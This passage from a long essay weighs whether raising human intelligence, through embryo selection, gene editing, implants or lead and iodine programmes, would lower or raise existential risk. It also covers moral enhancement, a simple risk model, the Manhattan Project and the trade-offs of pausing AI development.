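Benson-Tilsen himself raises another objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Existing institutions are partly adapted to the present level of intelligence, just as the body is adapted to its temperature. Regulators know roughly what today's scientists can do, as police do with today's criminals. A sudden change in intelligence would disrupt whatever ability society now has to control dangerous technology. The present level could therefore be safer than slightly higher or lower ones, and that would not be a coincidence.

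This objection is mainly about speed. If the Flynn effect was a real gain in ability, people in many countries gained about three IQ points a decade without governments losing control of their scientists. A slow rise across the whole population would probably be manageable too. The danger is greater if a small group becomes much smarter within a few years, because most adults, including legislators and judges, would gain little or nothing.

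### Narrow targets

Benson-Tilsen's other main argument is that extra intelligence should help good projects more than bad ones, because doing good takes more ideas than doing harm. Most ways of arranging matter are of no value to anyone, and only a small fraction are wonderful, so a good outcome is a much smaller target than a bad one. For instance, it is easier to pile up nuclear material that melts down than to build a reactor that heats up safely and yields useful power.

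People who don't mind causing harm also get more chances to learn. Someone trying to build AGI can fail hundreds of times and study each failure, because an AI that doesn't work harms nobody. But someone who wants a safe AGI may get only one attempt.

But protection can need more ideas than attack does and still gain less from them. Suppose a group is three ideas short of a pathogen that could end civilisation, and defenders are ten ideas short of reliable protection against it. If enhancement gives each side three more ideas, the attackers can make the pathogen while the defenders are still seven ideas short. Benson-Tilsen's argument is sound for dangers that people can already cause, where further ideas would add little to the harm, but weak for dangers just out of reach. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood and made nobody ill because it had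 used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that more skilled biologists might have noticed.

### Persson and Savulescu on moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu also start from the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good, but they reach the opposite conclusion. In a 2008 paper, "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement", they argued that science keeps making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, which puts them within reach of small groups and eventually individuals. A large population will always include a few people who want to use such weapons, and one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cognitive enhancement would bring that danger closer by speeding up science. The Oxford Martin School quotes their view that even the ordinary growth of knowledge is now "instrumentally bad for us on the whole", and that speeding it up by biomedical means would be worse.

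Their remedy was *moral enhancement*, which means changing people's motives or dispositions, by biological or other means, so that they act better. They mainly wanted to strengthen altruism and a sense of fairness. They believed that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups with simple tools, and that traditional moral education has improved it too slowly. They thought cognitive enhancement was too risky unless moral enhancement came with it, though they did not want to abandon it permanently.

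The bioethicist John Harris replied that cognitive enhancement is a promising kind of moral enhancement. *Slate* quotes him arguing that, unlike an automatic fear of snakes, hatred of other races or religions depends on false beliefs and bad reasoning, which education and greater intelligence can correct. Persson and Savulescu answered that people often know what is right and don't do it. A terrorist, for example, may understand that his victims will suffer, and intend it.

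This dispute depends partly on who is dangerous. Harris may be right about most prejudiced people, and enhancement could make society kinder on average. But Persson and Savulescu are worried about the rare person who would kill everyone, and a better average does not help if that person is unaffected. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* defends a position close to Harris's, that nobody can fully enhance a mind without also aiming at certain moral goods, because thinking well requires them. Honesty about evidence is plausibly one of these goods, but someone can have the honesty needed to build a bomb without having any mercy.

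Harris's second objection is that moral enhancement would threaten freedom, since people who cannot choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu replied that making people more altruistic would leave them as free as people who are naturally kind. They also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to commit a grave crime. People would lose only the freedom to commit such crimes, and Persson and Savulescu thought this loss could be worth accepting.

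Few people would trust whoever ran such a machine. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow asks a more basic question, whether the drugs Savulescu and Persson discuss would improve people morally at all. They can make people behave more pleasantly, but so can alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana, and hardly anyone thinks a friendly drunk has become a better person. Calling such drugs moral enhancement assumes a disputed account of what it means to act morally.

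Harris also objected that putting moral enhancement first would delay cognitive advances that could save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it would also delay moral enhancement, because finding a safe way to change people's motives is itself a hard scientific problem. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, emphasised what humanity would lose by holding science back. Persson and Savulescu replied that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. But delay carries slight risks of catastrophe too, so their reply does not settle the matter.

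The most serious practical problem with moral enhancement is that it might miss the most dangerous people, and its advocates themselves assume that one malicious person may be enough to end the world. Suppose that one person in 100 million would do so if able to, which is about 80 people today. If 90% of humanity took a perfect moral drug, and the 80 were as willing to take it as everyone else, eight dangerous people would remain. But people who want to kill everyone are unlikely to volunteer, so the number might stay close to 80. A compulsory programme might reach them, but it would give the government running it alarming power over its citizens' minds.

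### A small model of harm and protection

A simple model makes the dispute exact. Let *N* be the number of people able to cause an existential catastrophe, *q* the yearly chance that any one of them tries, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds despite society's defences. If the risk is small, then

yearly risk ≈ *N* × *q* × *s*.

Enhancement can change all three quantities. Persson and Savulescu expect it to raise *N*, and Harris expects it to lower *q*. Walker hopes wiser leaders will lower *q* and *s*. Benson-Tilsen's narrow-target argument implies that *s* will fall by more than *N* rises. If motives stay the same, total risk falls only when protection improves by a larger factor than the capacity for harm grows.

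Suppose that everyone gains 15 IQ points. If an IQ of about 136 is all it takes to cause a catastrophe, the number of people able to do it rises tenfold. In the table, a thousand people have the ability at first, each has a one in a million chance per year of trying, and defences stop half of all attempts. All these figures are invented.

| Situation | People able to cause a catastrophe | Attempts that succeed | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
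|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| After, same protection | 10,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 39% |
| After, half as many attempts succeed | 10,000 | 25% | 0.25% | 22% |
| After, a tenth as many succeed | 10,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| After, a twentieth as many succeed | 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.025% | 2.5% |

With ten times as many attempts, defences that used to stop 50% must now stop more than 95% to make the world safer than it was, and defences that used to stop 90% must stop more than 99%. Even halving the share of attempts that succeed would leave the world five times as dangerous as before.

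A tenfold improvement in defence may be achievable, because the number of people able to work on it has also risen. Two new defences that each fail 30% of the time, independently of each other, would let through 9% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, which just outweighs the tenfold rise in *N*. But ten times as many defenders may not make protection ten times better. If the success rate of attacks falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of defenders, it drops to about a third, and the total risk roughly triples.

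Timing matters as much as the final level of risk. If attackers gain their ability ten years before the new defences are ready, the risk over those ten years is 4.9%, the same as over a century before enhancement. An enhancement programme could therefore do more harm than good even if it eventually made humanity safer.

The model is biased against enhancement because intelligence is only one requirement for causing a catastrophe, along with materials, money and accomplices. A more intelligent population might add very few people to *N* where materials are the main obstacle, as with nuclear weapons, but could add many where the main obstacle is knowledge, as is increasingly the case with pathogens. The model also leaves out accidents and natural dangers. Someone who thinks that most background risk comes from accidents should be more optimistic about enhancement than the table implies, provided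 that people do not use their greater ability to run many more dangerous experiments.

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb is a useful historical test because it put some of the world's ablest scientists, including Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and John von Neumann, to work on an extremely dangerous technology. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

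These scientists were good at avoiding some errors. When Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues calculated that it was unfounded. Several also had unusual foresight. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned that using the bomb without notice would start an arms race. The following month Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman about the moral responsibility of using it.

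Their foresight had little effect on the outcome. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for the project. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. Some who stayed did not know about the evidence, while others wanted to end the war with Japan or see whether the bomb would work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a gifted physicist on the project who had spied for Moscow.

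The scientists took about three years to build the bomb, but the United States only began fitting electronic locks to its weapons in the early 1960s. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they exchanged messages, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. This supports Persson and Savulescu, because the capacity for harm arrived about two decades before important safeguards.

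Walker could point out that abandoning the bomb would have been difficult. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and published it, and if the Americans had given up the bomb, Stalin might have built the first one. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, mainly because the materials are hard to make. Great intelligence led to the bomb sooner but did not make it available to millions of people. An engineered pathogen would be a harder test of this argument, since people could copy it from instructions.

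### Whether enhanced people would speed alignment or AI

The same question arises for AI, where alignment work is protective but *capabilities research*, which makes AI systems more powerful, is dangerous. Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides. He says he does not believe several of the arguments he lists against enhancement, though some of them give him pause.

His case against enhancement starts by distinguishing two kinds of capabilities research. "Red" research scales up ideas that already work, using large amounts of money and computing power. "Blue" research looks for new ideas and can be done on ordinary computers. Red research is more likely to produce AGI soon, but governments can find and regulate its data centres. Blue research is hard even to define in a law. Because it depends on new ideas, he expects brilliant people to speed it up more than red research.

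Alignment also depends on ideas, but he thinks extra talent helps it less than it helps capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can quickly test a new idea on existing systems, and one good training method can improve many models. He argues that the most important alignment problems appear only in an actual AGI, so experiments reveal less. New insights are often reasons why a whole class of solutions must fail. A newcomer has to learn most of these before doing anything useful, so the work is hard to divide among a thousand people. It also requires patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own plans. These traits are less closely tied to IQ than technical skill is.

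Speeding up alignment and AI research equally would not be enough either. Suppose that alignment needs another 30 years of work at the present pace and AGI needs 20. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, alignment takes 15 years and AGI takes ten, so AGI still arrives first, and ten years sooner than it otherwise would. For alignment to be solved by the time AGI arrives, it must speed up at least one and a half times as much as AI research does, for example by tripling its pace while AI research doubles.

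Regulation might speed up least, because it depends more on patient explanation than on new ideas, and most legislators will be unenhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares the possible result to media piracy, where rule-breakers can outpace enforcement. He also fears that enhanced people might form a close community that shares the same mistakes, and that a society in awe of them might let them build AGI. More generally, he compares raising IQ without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

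His arguments in favour mostly concern what people would choose to build. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, AI companies would find it harder to claim that the world needs AGI to do this. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring research and negotiating treaties. If everyone had access to enhancement, the majority who do not want AGI would become better at restraining the minority who do. He speculates, with little evidence, that some gifted children are drawn to AI because bullying and bad schools have isolated them, and that they would prefer to work with other people if they had more peers.

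He also expects more intelligent AI researchers to recognise the danger of their own work. People easily ignore dangers that seem abstract and distant, but understanding a danger can make it feel immediate. Anyone who knows that a needle has just been in an HIV patient will pull their arm away, even though they can't see the virus. Today's leading AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warning if many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed than they are agreed that AGI was too dangerous to build.

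At present, great ability does not produce such agreement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks this fear is badly mistaken. People far more intelligent than these three might converge, but the evidence on myside bias gives little reason to count on it. A researcher with a fortune at stake also has a strong motive to remain unconvinced.

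Whether alignment or capabilities research benefits more may depend on how far enhancement raises intelligence. Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment needs extremely able people, whereas capabilities research can also use very able ones. If everyone gained 15 points, the number of people above 130 would rise sevenfold and the number above 160 would rise 43-fold. By his reasoning, the larger rise above 160 should favour alignment. But a programme that moved many people from 115 to 130 and produced hardly anyone above 160 would mostly help capabilities research.

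Even a 43-fold increase helps only if enough of these people choose to work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen observes that gifted people still go into Red research for money and status, despite years of public warnings about AI. Enhanced children would hear the same warnings and later get similar job offers.

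## Ways to raise human intelligence, with their gains and waiting times

Premise 4 is that enough extra intelligence can arrive in time. For most methods, researchers must first make the method work, and then the children who benefit must grow up. A child conceived in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047 and might be leading research in the 2050s. Methods that work on adults avoid the wait for children to grow up, but none has produced a large gain so far.

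### Lead, iodine and schooling

Lead damages the developing brain. A 2005 analysis of seven long-running studies, with 1,333 children in total, found that children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about four IQ points lower than children with 2.4. Children with 30 scored about three points lower still. The studies were observational, so these estimates depend on adjustments for factors such as the mother's IQ. UNICEF estimated in 2020 that about 800 million children, one in three worldwide, had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre. If preventing that exposure raised each of their IQs by three points, the average for all children would rise by one point.

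Treating children after exposure to lead doesn't seem to work. An American trial gave 780 toddlers either a drug that draws lead out of the blood or a placebo, and the treated children did no better on later tests. The gain from reducing exposure therefore goes to children who have not yet absorbed the lead, and it takes a full childhood to reach the adult population.

Iodine matters mostly before birth, because a pregnant woman needs it to make a hormone that her child's brain requires. Pooled Chinese studies found that children in severely deficient areas scored about 12 IQ points lower than children elsewhere, though those areas were also poorer. Mild deficiency seems to do much less harm. Iodine supplements given to mildly deficient pregnant women in a trial in India and Thailand did not change their children's test scores at age five or six. Nearly 90% of the world's households now use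 iodised salt, so humanity has already had most of this gain.

School raises test scores too. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies with more than 600,000 participants and estimated that an extra year of schooling adds between one and five IQ points. Norwegian districts lengthened compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times, which created a natural experiment. Men who had more schooling because of the reform scored 3.7 points higher per extra year when the army tested them at about 19. It is unclear how much of this gain is in general problem-solving ability and how much comes from practice at the kind of thing tests measure. Someone who already has a doctorate would also not gain 3.7 points from each further year of university.

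These gains have the strongest evidence in this section, and they would improve many lives. But they mostly bring people up to the level that healthy, well-schooled people already reach. Benson-Tilsen considers eliminating lead poisoning a priority, but he notes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that it would do little to raise humanity's maximum intelligence, which he thinks is what matters for existential risk.

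### Stimulant drugs

Drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate (Ritalin) act within hours, but the gain for most healthy people is negligible. Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues at the University of Melbourne gave 40 healthy adults three stimulants and a placebo in separate sessions, then set them knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but the moves were less useful. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Stimulants can help a tired person keep working, but there is little sign that they let anyone solve a problem that was previously beyond them.

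### How embryo selection works

During *in vitro fertilisation* (IVF), doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer one of the embryos to the womb. For embryo selection, a laboratory also takes a few cells from each embryo before the transfer, reads their DNA and ranks the embryos by a polygenic score.

To make such a score, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how much each common genetic variant is associated with a higher or lower result. They calculate a person's score by multiplying each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies the person carries, then adding these up across the genome. The usual measure of the score's accuracy is *r*², the share of the variance in IQ that it predicts.

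The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is approximately

gain = E(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2).

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. Across the population, predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × *r*. The formula divides by two because embryos from the same parents are siblings, and only half the genetic variance in a population lies within families. E(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With ten embryos and an *r*² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or about five points.

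| Embryos | *r*² = 0.05 | *r*² = 0.10 | *r*² = 0.20 | *r*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Adding embryos and improving the score both bring diminishing returns. Choosing among a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%, and doubling the variance that the score predicts raises it by about 40%.

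### Projections and evidence

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected that selection might have significant effects over the next 50 years but was unlikely to have drastic ones. They calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points if the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an *r*² of 0.50. No polygenic score has come close to that *r*², so their figure shows roughly what a nearly complete understanding of the genetics would make possible.

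In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing score that predicted 4.3% of the variance in IQ in a sample of young Greek men. They paired genomes at random, simulated the embryos each pair might produce, and found an average gain of about three IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and 2.5 from choosing among five. Almost all of the difference from the 2014 figure comes from *r*². They also projected that studies of around ten million people could raise the gain from ten embryos to about seven points.

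One company may already have got there with far less data. Tobias Wolfram, who works for the embryo-screening company Herasight, and his colleagues tested a new score in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). They compared siblings, which is the right test for embryos because chance alone determines which variants each sibling inherits. Strangers with different scores may also have grown up in different circumstances. In 4,642 British sibling pairs, a score one standard deviation higher went with a test result 0.355 standard deviations higher, slightly below the 0.406 found without comparing siblings. Putting 0.355 in place of *r* in the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos.

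Wolfram and his colleagues argue that the true figure is higher. The British test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and the scores of people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.61. This noise makes any predictor look worse than it is. After correcting for it, and including 736 pairs of American children who took a longer set of tests, they put the within-family correlation at 0.448, equivalent to an *r*² of 0.20. That would mean a gain of about 7.3 points from ten embryos and 5.5 from five.

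The correction is sound in principle, since parents care about a child's ability and not about luck on a short test. But nobody outside the company can check the score itself, because Wolfram and his colleagues withheld how they built it on the grounds that it is a commercial product. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejection over the missing details. Wolfram and his colleagues also built a second score from published data and report that it supports their main conclusions.

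Independent results are less favourable. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores can predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. The study itself found a larger drop within families than Wolfram did. The historian Emily Merchant told UC Davis that the latest score for years of education, a related trait, predicts about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. A drop that large would cut the gain from selection by roughly 40%.

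The geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks biology sets a low ceiling on the gains from embryo selection. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he cites a large study of siblings in which common variants accounted for 14% of the variance in IQ. Even a perfect genetic score based on those variants would then gain about six points from ten embryos, while one person's results on tests taken a month apart differ by eight points on average. Wolfram's corrected figure of 20% is above this ceiling, but the two may not conflict. If the tests in the sibling study were as noisy as the British one, the same correction would raise Gusev's ceiling to about 23%, or nearly eight points. The two sides therefore disagree about whether selecting from ten embryos adds roughly four points or roughly seven, and neither expects 15.

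### Why most parents would gain less

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Karavani and his colleagues say an IVF cycle typically yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman is 35, and 60% when she is 40. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to implant, in which case the couple has to use the second or third.

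In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. Without them, selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about three points. With realistic losses, the average gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Because the gain is proportional to *r*, rescaling his figures to Wolfram's corrected correlation gives about 1 and 1.7 points. A young woman with many healthy embryos would gain much more, and many patients would have no real choice of embryos.

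Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' mostly European participants. Among American children, Wolfram and his colleagues found that their score kept 66% of its effect in African Americans and about 59% in East Asians, though the East Asian estimate rests on only 136 children. A gain of 7.3 points would shrink to 4.8 for African Americans and 4.3 for East Asians.

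Selecting for several traits at once reduces the expected gain in each. If a couple gives equal weight to four unrelated traits, such as IQ and the risks of three diseases, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

An average gain guarantees little to any one family. Karavani and colleagues worked out an optimistic case in which the score predicts 15% of the variance in IQ and average parents choose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but it could easily fall between 88 and 125, and there is about a one in four chance that it will be below 100. They also studied 28 large families with grown children, using height because the score for height was much better. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five families that child was shorter than the family average.

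Selecting for one trait can change others. Karavani's team warned that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia, and that breeding cattle and chickens for production has given them serious health problems. Wolfram's team looked for such side effects among American children and found mostly good ones, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. They found no increase in autistic traits. But the children were nine or ten, and anorexia usually appears later.

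### What companies sell and where it is legal

Companies in the United States sell polygenic screening of embryos. WAER (2026) reported in May that Orchid Health predicts only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus Genomics screens for up to 2,000 traits, including IQ, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*. Fertility clinics do not offer such screening as standard care, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists several professional societies that have warned it is not ready.

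No one has measured the IQ gain in children born through polygenic embryo selection. The evidence for selection comes from models and from siblings conceived in the ordinary way. The first child born through selection arrived in 2020 and is now about six, so no one can fairly test its effect on adult IQ before about 2040.

American law does not restrict which traits parents may select for. Karavani and his colleagues reported in 2019 that much of Europe allowed genetic testing of embryos only when the risk of serious disease was high, that Britain kept a list of permitted conditions, and that Israel and China did not allow selection for traits. These rules are hard to enforce across borders. Some British patients have reportedly asked their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to Herasight, which ranks the embryos.

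### Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells

The number of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection. If a laboratory could turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, a couple might choose from a hundred embryos or more. With an *r*² of 0.20, choosing the best of a hundred would gain about 12 IQ points.

Repeated selection could go much further. A laboratory would make embryos from lab-grown eggs and sperm, choose the best, and turn its stem cells into the next round of eggs and sperm. Each round might take months, compared with about 25 years for a human generation. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add at most 65 IQ points, and less in practice because each round leaves less useful variation to select from. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013)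 suggested that, apart from brain emulation, this might be the only form of intelligence amplification with effects large enough to change the odds of building safe AI first.

Benson-Tilsen estimates a similar gain with a simple calculation. If a laboratory can produce a cell whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average, and the score's correlation with IQ is one-third, the expected IQ is 3.3 standard deviations above average, a gain of 50 points. This calculation extrapolates linearly to genomes that no human has ever had. The real gain could be much smaller if there are small errors in the estimated effects, or if variants that help separately interfere with each other in combination. Some of the weights in a score also reflect family background rather than biology, and selecting on those would not raise IQ.

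In 2012, researchers in Japan produced mouse pups from eggs grown from stem cells. In 2023 they made eggs from the cells of male mice, though only seven of 630 embryos became pups. Scientists have grown early precursors of human eggs and sperm but have not, in any published work, grown mature ones that could safely start a pregnancy. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is reproducing the special pattern of chemical marks that eggs and sperm carry on their DNA. These marks control which genes a cell uses, and an embryo without the right pattern does not develop properly.

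In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different approach. They moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei they had removed, then prompted each egg to discard half of its chromosomes. They made and fertilised 82 such eggs. About 9% developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Even if researchers perfect this method, it will need a donated egg for every egg it produces, so it might help infertile couples without providing hundreds of embryos to select from.

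Start-ups such as Conception, in California, plan to grow human eggs for patients. Nobody has reported a human birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm. Branwen guessed that repeated selection was more than ten years away and might not be feasible for decades. If it were ready in 2036, the first people it produced would turn 20 in about 2057.

Even if the method worked, it would face legal barriers in some countries. British law permits treatment only with eggs from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would almost certainly have to approve the method first, and Congress forbids federal funding of research that creates or destroys human embryos.

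### Embryo editing

To edit an embryo, a technician injects it with molecules that cut or rewrite DNA at chosen places. Editing can introduce genetic variants that neither parent has, whereas selection can only choose among the combinations that the parents happen to produce.

Nobody has measured a gain in intelligence from editing embryos, and it is unlikely to produce much gain soon. A typical variant shifts IQ by a small fraction of a point. If each edit added 0.2 points, a gain of five would take 25 successful edits in one embryo, and each edit adds to the risk of damaging the DNA elsewhere. It is also hard to know which variants to edit. A polygenic score can work well by using variants that merely sit close to the ones that affect intelligence, because relatives inherit both together, but editing those neighbouring variants would have no effect.

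The only children known to have had their genomes edited as embryos are three girls born in China in 2018 and 2019. The scientist responsible, He Jiankui, tried to make them resistant to HIV, but he did not achieve the exact change he intended, and some cells in the embryos carried different edits from others. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby called KJ Muldoon for a deadly metabolic disease by correcting a single gene in his liver. The treatment was a success, but it was one edit to one organ after birth, and he will not pass it on to any children.

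Several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work towards editing embryos. They say they want to prevent serious disease. No births have resulted. Since 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain and China also prohibit starting such pregnancies. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues counted about 75 countries with such a ban and found none that expressly allowed the practice.

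Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid both the legal bars on altering embryos and the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, but this is a guess. Nobody knows how to deliver the edits to enough of the brain's cells, and many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood.

### Brain implants and emulation

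A *brain-computer interface* records signals from neurons and passes them to a machine, and some can send signals back. In people, these devices have so far only restored lost abilities. By early 2026, Neuralink had reported about 20 trial participants, mostly people with paralysis, who use its implant to move a cursor or play games by thinking. Other groups have decoded words from the brain signals of people who can no longer speak. No implant has raised a healthy person's ability to solve problems, though Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, has talked for years about merging people with AI.

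Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, but Benson-Tilsen estimates that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections. He also points out that present electrodes kill more neurons than they record. The deeper problem is that nobody knows what a computer should send to the brain to make it think better. He therefore prefers to link parts of the brain to each other, or even one brain to another, since neurons can already use signals from other neurons. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), he writes that he sees no clear way to greatly amplify intelligence with any of these methods. Regulators approve implant trials for patients whose condition justifies brain surgery, and healthy volunteers have no such condition.

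*Brain emulation* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy could in principle run faster than the original, and people could duplicate it or experiment on it. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many.

A wiring diagram is also far from enough to reproduce a mind. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists understand the fast signals in neurons much better than the slower changes, over seconds and longer, that thinking and learning depend on. His main objection to emulation is that it is dangerous, because partial success could teach people how to build AGI. No law specifically prohibits emulation, and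 there is no credible estimate of when it will be possible.

### What a whole generation would gain

If 1% of births came from embryo selection and each of these children gained five IQ points, the average for that year's births would rise by 0.05 points, too little to notice. Even 1% is ambitious, because IVF of any kind now accounts for less than 1% of the world's births.

The effect on adults would be slower still. If every baby born from next year gained five points, they would make up a third of adults after 40 years, in a stable population where people live to 80. The adult average would have risen by less than two points. Schooling has probably raised it by more than that in many countries within living memory.

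Advocates look instead at the number of exceptionally able people, which can change a lot even when the average hardly moves. The table compares three programmes, assuming that IQ follows a bell curve even at very high scores and that the parents have average IQs.

| Programme | Rise in the average | People above 145, per million births | People above 160, per million births |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,350 | 32 |
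| 1% of births gain 5 points | 0.05 | 1,375 | 33 |
| All births gain 5 points | 5 | 3,830 | 123 |
| 0.1% of births gain 50 points | 0.05 | 1,980 | 284 |

The second and fourth programmes raise the average by the same amount, but the second adds one person with an IQ above 160 per million births, while the fourth multiplies the number of such people by nine. The fourth also produces more than twice as many of them as giving everybody five points. Anyone who thinks existential risk depends on a few people having very good ideas will therefore care much more about whether a 50-point method can ever work than about how many parents use today's screening.

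Present methods can't produce such people. Embryo selection at its best offers a gain of about seven IQ points to couples with ten healthy embryos, and the only projections of 50 or more rely on steps that nobody has yet performed in human cells. If background risk is the only concern, the wait is tolerable. At the yearly rate implied by Ord's estimates, waiting until 2057 would carry a risk of about 2.7%, and most of the risk humanity faces would still lie ahead. Premise 4 is therefore weaker on the size of the gains than on their timing, at least before considering AI, which may allow much less time.

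## The existential cost of slowing AI

According to the *trade-off argument*, slowing AI prolongs humanity's exposure to background risk, which counts against any safety the delay brings. A well-aligned superintelligence might design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, find people building weapons, and help governments avoid wars. If it could end most background risk, each year of delay would add an avoidable risk of about 0.09%, the annual rate implied by Ord's estimates.

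Delay also gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe. Waiting another year therefore makes sense only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in background risk.

### Short pauses and permanent bans

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the risks of building AI and of never building it in October 2023, after an online debate about pausing AI. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. If humanity never built it, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that within a hundred years everyone would be dead or civilisation would be in a decline like Venezuela's. He thought synthetic biology was the most likely cause of extinction. If it didn't kill everyone, he expected stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates to cause the decline.

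Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so he thought a short, well-designed pause would add little to them and might make AI much safer. He therefore did not take 20% being less than 50% as a reason to build AI as fast as possible. But he thought a permanent ban on AI would expose humanity to all of the other dangers. Genetic enhancement was the only other technology he thought could change this outlook, and he considered it even easier to ban.

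His 50% includes declines from which a civilisation could recover, so his estimate of existential risk would be lower. A reader also objected that the evidence for such a decline was thin. Some of Alexander's sources described slower innovation or the rising cost of services, and neither implies collapse. In another source, Alexander had argued that falling birth rates would do little harm before 2100.

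A short pause may become a long one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) gave a 10% to 50% chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary measure, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that hardly anyone could build it. American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, although building new plants is legal.

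Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default. If companies must prove that a new system is safe, they may fail for decades, since nobody knows how to verify that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. Ending a pause also becomes more frightening the longer it lasts, because chips keep improving and developers could suddenly train much more powerful systems once the rules allowed it. The unused computing power that builds up during a pause is called a *compute overhang*.

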